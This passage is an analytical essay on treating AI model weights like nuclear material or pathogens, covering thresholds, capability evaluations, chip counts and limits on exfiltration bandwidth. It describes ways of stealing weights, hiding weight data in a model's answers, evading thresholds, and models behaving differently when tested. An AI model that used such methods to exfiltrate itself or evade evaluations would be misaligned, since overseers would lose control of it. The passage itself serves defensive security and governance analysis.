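| Schedule 2 chemicals | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | A plant handling more must be on the country's declaration |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | A plant producing more must be on the country's declaration |
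| Ricin (US rule) | 1,000 mg | A researcher with more must register |
| Botulinum toxin (US rule) | 1 mg | A researcher with more must register |
| Living select agents (US rule) | none | Any amount requires registration, apart from special exemptions |

The chemical thresholds resemble the IAEA's significant quantities. A tonne of a chemical remains a tonne until somebody makes more or uses some, so the amount limits the size of a possible attack. The thresholds also reflect commercial use. Manufacturers use large amounts of phosgene to make plastics, for example, and a limit of a few kilograms would cover many ordinary plants.

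The American toxin limits work in a similar way. They range from 1 mg for botulinum toxin to 10,000 mg for two fungal toxins. Each limit applies to the total that one researcher, doctor or company controls at any time, so a researcher cannot stay below it by splitting the toxin among several experiments. Suppliers must check who the recipient is and why they need the toxin, even when the amount is small.

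The rule exempts small amounts of toxins, but it has no exempt amount for living agents. It excludes only dead or inactivated microbes, those still in their natural surroundings and certain weakened strains. For example, a researcher may hold up to 1 mg of botulinum toxin without registering, but has to register for any viable culture of the bacteria that produce it. The rule also covers genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, since someone with that material may be able to make the virus.

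Record-keeping rules also treat toxins and living agents differently. *Records*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a laboratory to record the initial and current quantity of each toxin. For living agents in long-term storage, the laboratory must record the containers it received, where it keeps them and who moves them. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2022) requires laboratories to update the recorded amount of toxin in a vial after each use, but does not require an inventory of living agents in current experiments. Laboratories must keep these agents in a registered, secure place and allow access only to people the government has approved.

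Some experts consider counting stored vials a poor safeguard for biological agents. An insider can take a drop from a vial, grow it elsewhere and leave the number of vials unchanged. In 2009, a committee of the US National Academies recommended that laboratories account for agents mainly by controlling access, because the agents can replicate. The committee warned that relying too heavily on vial counts creates "a false sense of security", according to Science Codex's *Securing biological select agents and toxins*. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a review of later advice from federal panels, the plans that followed also favoured records without quantities for biological agents.

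The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, but it does not set any amounts. The same flask could therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. Quantity still matters as evidence, because a country would struggle to justify having thousands of litres of anthrax.

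In 1994, governments set up a group to negotiate a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Its mandate included lists of agents and "their threshold quantities" as possible criteria. Russia wanted such thresholds. Other delegations objected that a small stock can quickly grow into a large one, and that a numerical limit might appear to permit any amount below it. The talks collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the convention still has no inspectorate. *Systematic approach towards establishing a National Inventory of Dangerous Pathogens* notes that international agreements tell governments to account for dangerous pathogens but offer little guidance on which ones or how.

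### How far weights resemble pathogens

These rules suggest that regulators set quantity thresholds for substances that stay at a fixed amount, but control who may have substances that can reproduce, for what purpose and under what containment. Model weights can be copied, so they belong in the second group. An inspectorate for them could borrow much from the American rules, including approved staff, registered locations and a record of every entry.

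In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage describes inspectors who would check that chips are not disappearing from data centres and that nobody is sneaking weights out on thumb drives. The first check is stocktaking, and the second is monitoring what leaves the site, which the IAEA also does with its seals and cameras.

Biological rules offer a way to make theft harder, but they offer little help with timely detection. American laboratories must report a theft or loss immediately, which in practice means once they discover it. The inventory rules have no equivalent to the IAEA's goal of detecting a loss within a month of its happening, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no routine inspections that could meet such a deadline.

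Weights also differ from pathogens in ways that make some aspects of control harder. Growing a pathogen takes skill, equipment and time, and the culture may die or mutate, while copying a file takes no biological skill and produces an exact copy. A laboratory can kill a culture and test that nothing in it survives, but nobody can run such a test on copies they have not found. The select-agent rule covers physical genetic material but not the published sequence of a virus. Weights are pure data, so a regulator has no equivalent material to control.

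Other differences make weights easier to control than pathogens. Many pathogens occur in nature, so locking up laboratory stocks does not remove every source. A model's weights come only from training, and at first only the developer has them. A pathogen can also spread from person to person on its own, while a model runs only on chips that somebody has to power.

Under the American rule on weakened strains, the government may exempt a strain that no longer poses a severe threat, but the exemption ends if somebody restores its virulence, and the laboratory that restored it has to register again. Developers similarly train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article says that fine-tuning can remove such guardrails cheaply. A thief who removes them will not tell anybody, so a regulator would have to judge the weights by what a thief could turn them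 into.

### The case against the nuclear model

Several critics reject the nuclear model for AI altogether. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) of Chatham House, a London research institute, base their case on physical evidence. A bomb requires special materials that inspectors can detect from tiny traces. AI is software that companies increasingly design for mass use, and open models make it harder still to contain. Afina and Lewis conclude that neither the IAEA nor its verification methods would work for AI. They prefer approaches such as that of the American drug regulator, which reviews products before they go on sale.

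They also wrote, in June 2023, that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, but the argument about containment does not depend on that judgement. They overstate the nuclear record when they describe the IAEA's safeguards as extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq. The agency's difficulties with large plants show that even physical material can be hard to account for.

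The same problem affects judgements about what a model can do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with missiles inspected under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, and any trained expert could check the result. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour before it occurs, because researchers cannot yet read a model's internal workings well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector may therefore use a hash to identify the exact file on a drive and still not know how dangerous the model is.

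In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. In their view, AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smuggling and more efficient algorithms weaken chip controls, and companies have commercial reasons to spread their models widely. AI is also useful in almost every industry, so restricting it sacrifices far more benefits than restricting plutonium does. Horowitz and Kahn would rely on standards bodies and existing regulators.

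Their argument is strongest for models that anyone can download. A developer that keeps its weights private excludes other people from them until the first copy gets out. After that, as they argue, no cartel could restore control.

Horowitz and Kahn also challenge the idea of a threshold. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so it makes sense to ask how much plutonium a first bomb needs. They think AI's value rises continuously with performance, though they allow that superintelligence might be an exception. If they are right, any threshold for which models matter will be more arbitrary than the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, which specialists already dispute. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, adds that a significant quantity of computing power would keep changing as algorithms improved.

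Ian Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, objects on political grounds. He argues that governments built nuclear safeguards because they agreed on the threat, and that nobody had yet established how AI might destroy the world. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, accepts that consensus matters but adds that, even with an agreed threat, the IAEA can only report violations, and the Security Council may not act on them. Both problems would remain even if model weights were easy to count.

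The critics mostly judge the nuclear model as a whole, while two replies consider its parts separately. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because finding out why a nuclear method would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Her review also notes that Sastry and colleagues, who want to adapt the logic of uranium controls to chips, accept that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine chip controls.

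In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools separately to see whether each has a use in AI. She takes no position on an IAEA for AI. Many of the tools, though not all, depend on measuring nuclear material. She gives the highest rating to a public database of news, research papers, company announcements and shipping records, modelled on one that IAEA analysts use to check what governments tell them. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by developers next, since they already publish some information about their models.

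Neither tool requires counting weights. They could help analysts notice an undeclared project or a suspicious purchase, though a quiet theft might leave no trace in public sources. Krawec also adapts the IAEA's physical inventory listing, the itemised record of nuclear material that a plant submits for its material balance. Her version lists chips, memory, storage and other equipment in a data centre, but not model weights. She rates it the least feasible of the three in the short term, because no international body has the power to demand one.

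## What could count as a significant quantity of AI

An inspectorate for AI would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to guard, even if nobody can count the copies. Critics of the IAEA's figures still accept kilograms as the unit for nuclear material, because a bomb needs plutonium or uranium and inspectors can weigh both.

AI has no obvious unit. The main candidates are the compute used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, a complete set of its weights, and the chips needed to run it. A good unit would be tied to a specific harm, measurable by outsiders, and hard to get round.

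### Training compute

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute.

| Law | Training compute | Status | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reports, protection against theft |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework from the largest developers |
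| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Risk management plan, user protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | In force from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with some additions |

The EU figure only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the regulated class, called models with systemic risk. A company whose model exceeds the figure can contest this by showing that the model is not capable enough to pose such a risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. Under the AI Act's *Article 51*, the European Commission can also add a smaller model to the class if its abilities justify it. The duties in the table come from The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), and the enforcement date comes from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

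California's law counts compute from later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's bill originally also required a training cost above $100 million, but the final version adopts California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor's signature in March 2026 settled the text (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). South Korea's science ministry set the country's threshold in the decree that accompanies its AI Basic Act, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

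Legislators use compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, in a fairly predictable way, though nothing in particular happens to a model at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that worrying abilities are likely to appear first in the most capable models, so a compute threshold covers those few models and leaves smaller companies alone. He adds that researchers have argued fiercely about such thresholds but have lacked a good alternative. Compute is also practical because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

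Training compute is only loosely linked to any specific harm. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP may be better at biology, poetry and tax law than a smaller one, but the compute figure does not show which of these abilities matters. Extra compute also does not always improve ability much. Ord cites xAI's Grok 4, which used about 10²⁶ FLOP in the later stages of training without much apparent improvement.

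Outsiders can roughly estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of its training data. The 400-billion-weight model in the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU threshold and below California's. An inspector could also estimate compute from the hardware. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 chips running for three months, and 10²⁵ takes about 3,200. Large data centers are hard to hide, but counting their chips does not show what the chips were used for.

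When developers don't publish a model's training compute, analysts have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group, identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. For some image and video generators, it had to judge from users' preferences and the company's computing resources. Regulators also depend heavily on what companies tell them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that three civil-society groups and several researchers signed an open letter urging EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute use.

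The easiest way around a training threshold is to use more compute when running the model. A modern model can work through a problem at length before it answers, or try many answers and keep the best. According to Ord, a tenfold increase in inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform like one trained with 10²⁷. It would still fall below every threshold in the table. The gains level off, often after inference compute has increased by a factor of a few hundred or a few thousand, but developers keep finding ways to raise that limit.

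Ord would keep compute thresholds, because the most capable models are still likely to need a lot of compute and also benefit from extra inference. He suggests a possible second threshold of about 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained further to use heavy inference, but concedes that this would complicate a simple rule. The existing thresholds will also need regular revision as training becomes more efficient. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that the Commission had not committed to changing the EU threshold, despite calls from experts and governments.

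*Case Study*, Moritz von Knebel's review of IAEA safeguards and their lessons for AI, suggests exempting developers who use less than a "significant quantity" of compute. The term comes from the IAEA, and the amount is still "to be determined". Von Knebel's main concern is that heavy regulation could push small developers out of the market. He models the exemption on the IAEA's lighter treatment of countries with little or no nuclear material.

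His quantity, though, would be used to decide who needs inspecting at all, whereas the SQ is the amount whose loss inspectors must be able to detect. Elsewhere he suggests that a developer might be in breach if it used more compute than it had declared, by some set percentage. That is closer to the IAEA's accounting, because it resembles a rule on material unaccounted for, and it would work without any view on how much compute is dangerous.

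### Demonstrated capability

A regulator can tie a threshold to harm by testing what a model does. California's law specifies the harms in its definition of catastrophic risk, which is the risk that, in a single incident, a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing over $1 billion of damage. The model might do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

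The law lets companies set the thresholds. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk, and review it every year. The leading developers already had such frameworks. In the versions from early to mid-2025, Anthropic's threshold was significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's was meaningfully helping novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's was substantially increasing the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. The frameworks also had thresholds for cyberattacks and for automating AI research.

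Anthropic applied its weapons threshold in a way very close to the IAEA's "cannot be excluded" standard. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it strengthened protections against misuse and theft of the weights because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with its ChatGPT agent, without definite evidence that the system had reached the threshold.

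Evaluators usually identify the steps that would stop a novice from making a weapon, then test whether the model helps with them. They ask it expert questions, have it diagnose failed laboratory procedures and set it longer tasks that involve software tools. They need a version of the model that does not refuse, since a thief could remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Some also run trials in which one group works with the model and another has only ordinary sources. In Anthropic's trial for Opus 4, participants had to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored an average of 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. But the groups were small, and planning on paper is much easier than laboratory work.

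A made-up trial shows how much the size of the groups matters. Suppose 2 of 20 people succeed at a difficult task without a model and 5 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate has risen from 10% to 25%, which would be alarming if it were real. But even if the model made no difference, chance alone would put at least five of those seven successes in the model's group about one time in five. The number of people needed in each group for a reliable answer is roughly

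n = 3.29² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The factor of 3.29 is the one Miller used for Rokkasho, with the same chances of detection and false alarm. To detect a rise from 10% to 25%, evaluators would need about 134 people in each group. Few trials with a realistic and dangerous task are likely to be that large.

Larger groups would not remove all the uncertainty. If a model fails a test, the evaluators may have prompted it poorly or stopped too early, so a poor score shows only what they managed to get out of it. Ord points out that a single quick answer is also weak evidence of what a model could do if run for longer. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models therefore requires developers to take inference compute into account. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

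"Cannot be excluded" is a sensible standard under these conditions, because evaluators do not have to prove that the danger exists. But the harder it is to rule a danger out, the greater the number of harmless models above the threshold. Evaluators also have to test each new model and each substantial modification, whereas the IAEA needed to settle only once how much plutonium matters, because all plutonium of a given isotopic make-up behaves alike.

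Outside inspectors can make such a finding only if the developer lets them use the model, preferably without its safeguards. The European Commission gained the power to demand access in August 2026, but its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Its AI Office is still asking experts how to conduct evaluations embedded with developers, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large AI companies under a law signed in July 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). A year is a long time between audits when developers release several models a year.

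A developer could avoid the threshold by testing its model half-heartedly. Von Knebel cites Iraq as a warning, because the IAEA had met all its inspection goals there before the secret programme came to light. Like any other target, a capability threshold can fail in this way if the company that gains from a low score also designs the test.

### One complete set of weights

Once evaluators have placed a model above a capability threshold, one complete set of its weights is an easy choice for the significant quantity. The test then becomes a yes-or-no category instead of an amount, as in the US rules on living pathogens.

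The category needs a careful definition of "complete". A thief can compress the weights, fine-tune them or merge them with another model's and still have a model with much the same abilities, so a rule would have to cover every working model derived from the original. EU guidelines already take a similar approach to general-purpose models. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller or more efficient variant of a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose.

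Distillation is harder to regulate. Someone with ordinary paid access can ask a model many questions and train another model on the answers, without ever having the original weights. The new model is usually weaker than the original, but it may keep some of the dangerous abilities. A rule about weight files would not cover it at all, so the regulator would have to test the new model from scratch.

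Because inspectors cannot rule out hidden copies, the category is most useful for deciding what to protect. It clearly defines which files need the strictest security and which thefts a developer must report, even if only one copy is stolen.

Current law does not yet use it this way. California requires the largest developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but exfiltration counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that learned of a theft before anyone had used the weights would not have to report it under that clause, whereas the IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium before it could be made into a bomb.

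### The chips needed to run the model

Inspectors can at least count the chips that run a model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 chips. Such chips usually come in servers of eight, so a thief would probably use two servers with 16 chips. If the thief compressed the weights to half a byte each, they would fit on seven chips in a single server.

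Ten thousand simultaneous copies would need fewer than 130,000 chips, because one set of weights in memory can serve many users or tasks at once. A running copy here means one conversation or one agent, which is a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Each copy needs its own working memory to hold intermediate results from everything it has read and written so far. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, found that long agent conversations strain the memory on the chips, so operators move some of this data to slower storage.

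Sixteen chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 280 after loading the weights. If each running copy needs 5 gigabytes, the group can support 56. The answer changes a great deal with that assumption:

| Working memory per running copy | Copies per group of 16 chips | Chips for 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 280 | 576 |
| 5 GB | 56 | 2,864 |
| 20 GB | 14 | 11,440 |

The number of chips needed also depends on speed. At two FLOP per weight per token, a trillion-weight model needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP for each token, so a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second can produce about 200 tokens a second. The 10,000 copies therefore need at least 1,000 chips to write 20 tokens a second each, and 576 would be too few. But many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which lowers this minimum considerably. Larger groups of chips save memory because they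 hold fewer duplicate sets of weights. In groups of 64, the middle row would need only 832 chips for memory.

A reasonable central estimate for a significant quantity is about 3,000 chips, roughly the number needed to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. This estimate could be several times too high or too low.

The calculation separates harms that need one running copy from those that need thousands. A group trying to make a biological weapon needs good advice from perhaps a single copy over weeks or months. Sixteen chips are more than enough for that, but many universities and ordinary companies have that many, so a threshold low enough to cover the group would cover them too. The group could also easily avoid the threshold by renting chips or running the model slowly on older ones.

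Some harms require many copies working in parallel, such as a cyberattack on thousands of organisations at once or a state automating research on the scale of a large laboratory. A threshold in the low thousands of chips would make sense for these harms, and draft treaties already propose limits on clusters of chips. But Ord points out that inference, unlike training, does not need all its chips in one place, so the owner could evade the threshold by spreading them over many sites.

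Fewer chips can also do the same work over a longer time. In the middle row of the table, one group of 16 chips could do in 179 days what 10,000 copies do in a day. That delay would spoil a surprise attack on thousands of networks. It might matter less to a research programme with no urgent deadline, provided the work does not depend on running thousands of experiments side by side. A threshold for research would therefore have to limit the number of chips multiplied by the time they run.

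### Whether weights are worth stealing without chips

If a model's performance depends increasingly on how much compute it uses while running, the weights alone are worth less to a thief. Ord (2025) made this argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February, writing that the change would lower the importance of securing weights. He had softened this to "somewhat lower" by the October version.

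He imagines that training compute levels off at about the level of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, while the inference compute used for each task rises a hundredfold. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, so stealing the weights saves little if inference makes up most of the total cost. In the example above, a thief with 16 chips could run 56 copies. If each copy needed 100 times as much compute to work at the same speed, those chips would supply only about half of what one copy needs.

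The same change would also limit the legitimate owner. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model could then run millions of copies of it. A hundredfold rise in inference would cut this to tens of thousands, but the owner would still have far more chips than most thieves. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from January 2025, similarly argued that terrorists would struggle to pay for much output from a stolen model, and that between two states with the same model, the one with more chips and power could come out ahead.

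Ord makes an exception for thieves who need only a few answers. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon might pay 100 times the usual price for a handful of tasks. Heavy inference even increases this danger, because it lets weaker models reach the necessary level and so gives the thief more models to choose from. Ord's argument is therefore weaker for harms that need one copy than for harms that need thousands.

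It also depends on where developers spend the extra compute. They can use heavy inference to produce good answers and then train a new model to match them straight away, which puts the ability back into the weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. With its full search through possible moves, it reached a rating of 5,185, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Without any search, the trained network still scored 3,055, which is professional level. A thief with almost no computing power who took only the network would have had a very strong player. Developers have also kept improving their models through training since Ord wrote, so the levelling-off he imagined has not happened.

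Falling costs seem at first to weaken his argument further. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. According to a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, the cost of a given level of ability fell by a factor of 10 to 100 within 6 to 18 months. A tenfold fall every two years would offset a hundredfold rise in inference in four years, and a tenfold fall every six months would offset it in one.

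A thief would not get all of this saving, however. Prices for a given level of performance fall partly because developers build smaller models that match older, larger ones. Someone who stole a trillion-weight model would still have to run a trillion weights, unless he had the skill and chips to distil it into a smaller one. He would benefit directly only from better chips and software. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a more relevant figure. It reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power of its chips had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. At that pace, a hundredfold saving would take about eight years. Even this may overstate the thief's gain, since some of the improvement probably comes from newer chips that he may not have.

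More efficient inference also helps the model's owner, so it does not close the gap between someone with 16 chips and someone with 100,000. It matters more for harms that take a fixed amount of work, such as breaking into a particular number of networks, because they need fewer and fewer chips. A threshold of 3,000 chips would therefore have to come down over time.

Ord is right that a thief without chips gains much less from stolen weights if he needs to use them on a large scale. That is little reason to relax security, because the most worrying harms possible with a single copy require few chips, and the states most able to steal weights often have many chips.

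### The candidates compared

No candidate does as well as kilograms of plutonium on all three tests, but combining them can offset their individual weaknesses. Training compute can serve as an easy first screen to decide which models need testing. A capability finding can then determine which of those models are dangerous, and one complete set of a dangerous model's weights becomes the quantity to protect. Chip counts help with harms that require computing at scale. The capability finding is the weakest part, because the rule about weights depends on it and evaluators cannot yet make it with much precision.

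| Candidate | Tied to a specific harm? | Can an outsider measure it? | Does it resist cheap workarounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely; more compute tends to improve many abilities at once | Roughly; exact totals come from the developer | Poorly, because a smaller model can use more inference |
| Demonstrated capability | Yes, if the threshold names the harm | Only with access to the model, and with wide uncertainty | Partly; weak testing can hide an ability |
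| One complete set of weights above a capability threshold | Yes, through the threshold | Yes for the developer's file, no for copies elsewhere | Partly; a rule can cover altered files, but distillation avoids it |
| Enough chips for one running copy (about 16) | No; many ordinary users have as many | Hardly, because there are too many owners | No |
| Enough chips for 10,000 running copies (about 3,000) | Yes, for harms that need scale | Yes, if the chips are in known data centres | Partly; owners can spread chips out or take longer |

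## How long it takes to steal weights and how long to notice

Once a thief has one copy of a model on his own machine, he can duplicate it in minutes. But to get that first copy over a network, he has to move a very large file out of the developer's systems, and the developer controls how fast data can leave. Nuclear inspectors can visit a plutonium store more often, but they cannot make a can of plutonium take three months to remove.

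### Transfer time

The time needed comes from a simple division:

transfer time = file size ÷ permitted outgoing bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can carry per second, usually measured in bits. A byte is eight bits, so a model of one terabyte (TB, or 1,000 gigabytes) is 8 trillion bits. The table's last column assumes the developer has a 5% chance each day of noticing the transfer while it lasts.

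| Permitted outgoing rate | Time to move 1 TB | Chance of noticing before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | About 0.05% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | About 5% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 38% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | Over 99% |

On that assumption, the chance of noticing is 1 − 0.95^days. It is 5% after one day, 40% after ten and 90% after about 45.

A developer can also choose a detection goal and calculate the bandwidth limit needed to meet it. For a 90% chance of noticing in time, the transfer has to last 45 days, which requires a limit of about 2 Mbit/s. For 95%, the top of the range that the IAEA's advisers suggested for nuclear diversion, it has to last 58 days, which requires 1.6 Mbit/s. Better monitoring allows a higher limit. With a 50% chance of noticing each day, the developer could reach 90% in a little over three days and allow 28 Mbit/s.

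The alarm also has to leave time to cut the connection, so the condition for a timely warning becomes

detection time + response time < transfer time

For plutonium, the deadline for detecting a diversion was the conversion time, which is how long it takes to turn the material into the metal components of a bomb. Governments may also have some time to act after weights are stolen, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. The best deadline for detecting a theft of weights is therefore the end of the transfer, which the developer can delay by lowering the limit on how fast data can leave its network.

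The limit has to apply to the total rate across all exits, because a thousand servers that may each send 1 Mbit/s can together send 1 Gbit/s, enough to move the terabyte in just over two hours. A smaller file takes proportionally less time.

The calculation covers only what leaves through the developer's own network. It does not cover someone who carries a storage drive out of the building, an insider with permission to copy the weights to a place with looser limits, or a thief who takes them from a partner. Anthropic, for example, offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the company's promise to withstand corporate espionage therefore has to cover spies working for those three firms. A bandwidth limit at Anthropic would not slow down a thief inside a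 partner's data centre.

### What developers and their advisers prescribe

RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 32 experts in security and AI for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the usual reference for protecting weights. The report defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some measures that slow or reveal copying |
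|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who gets access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Monitoring of weight copies across the company's network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder; automatic alerts for unusual activity |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; isolated storage |
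| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network |

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely disrupt ordinary work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because the machines that hold weights send out very different amounts of data. A storage vault rarely needs to send anything out, so a limit of 1 Mbit/s might be plenty. A popular chatbot might send its users 1 TB of text a day, an average of 93 Mbit/s. A limit high enough for this traffic would also let a thief copy out a 1 TB model in about a day.

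In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, sets out a first version of the requirements for AI data centres for reaching that level. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapted the five levels to the methods and know-how behind AI models. Bandwidth limits offer little protection for these insights, since an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. But a thief who learns how to train a model still has to pay for the training.

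Anthropic, for example, has publicly described its limits on outbound data, which it introduced in "preliminary" form in May 2025 along with the stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. If unusual traffic suggests a theft, its security systems can block the connection. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to finish copying the weights before being detected.

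By February 2026, Anthropic listed the limits among its main controls, as a way to make stealing weights "more time-consuming and detectable". A second employee also has to approve access to the weights, and staff with special cloud privileges have to log in again every hour. But Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks, who include many of the attackers that RAND's SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. Anthropic's descriptions give no figure for the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

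In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years, but by October, after building prototypes, it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027 (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, 2026).

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether its servers' answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began to sign all its internal token traffic, attaching a code that reveals any later change. The signatures have revealed one harmless fault so far. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the prototype was originally meant to detect attackers who tamper with a model. Researchers have found that a similar check can also help against theft.

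### Checking a server's answers

A server that answers customers has to send out a lot of text. Attackers who took control of it could hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit this.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one using random numbers, which the computer generates from a starting number called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a second computer with the same model can repeat the choice. In the proposed system, a separate, trusted server does this for a random sample of answers and compares the tokens. The check takes less computation than writing the answers, because the model can process a finished text in one pass.

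The two computers will not agree perfectly even if nobody has interfered. Tiny rounding differences can change the result when two tokens are almost equally likely to win. In the experiments this left the choice open at about 2% of positions. Hidden data has to fit into those gaps, or it produces mismatches that the checker can flag. The most that one token can carry without being flagged is

hidden bits = log₂(number of tokens the checker would accept)

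A token can carry hidden information only if the checker would accept more than one token at that position, and two acceptable tokens allow one bit. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, an answer could carry at most 0.02 hidden bits per token on average, compared with about 17 for a free choice from a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they found that an attacker could hide data in less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. If a service sends out 1 TB of text a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days with the check, compared with about one day without it. The check would in effect limit stolen data to under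 0.5 Mbit/s while customers still received the full 93 Mbit/s.

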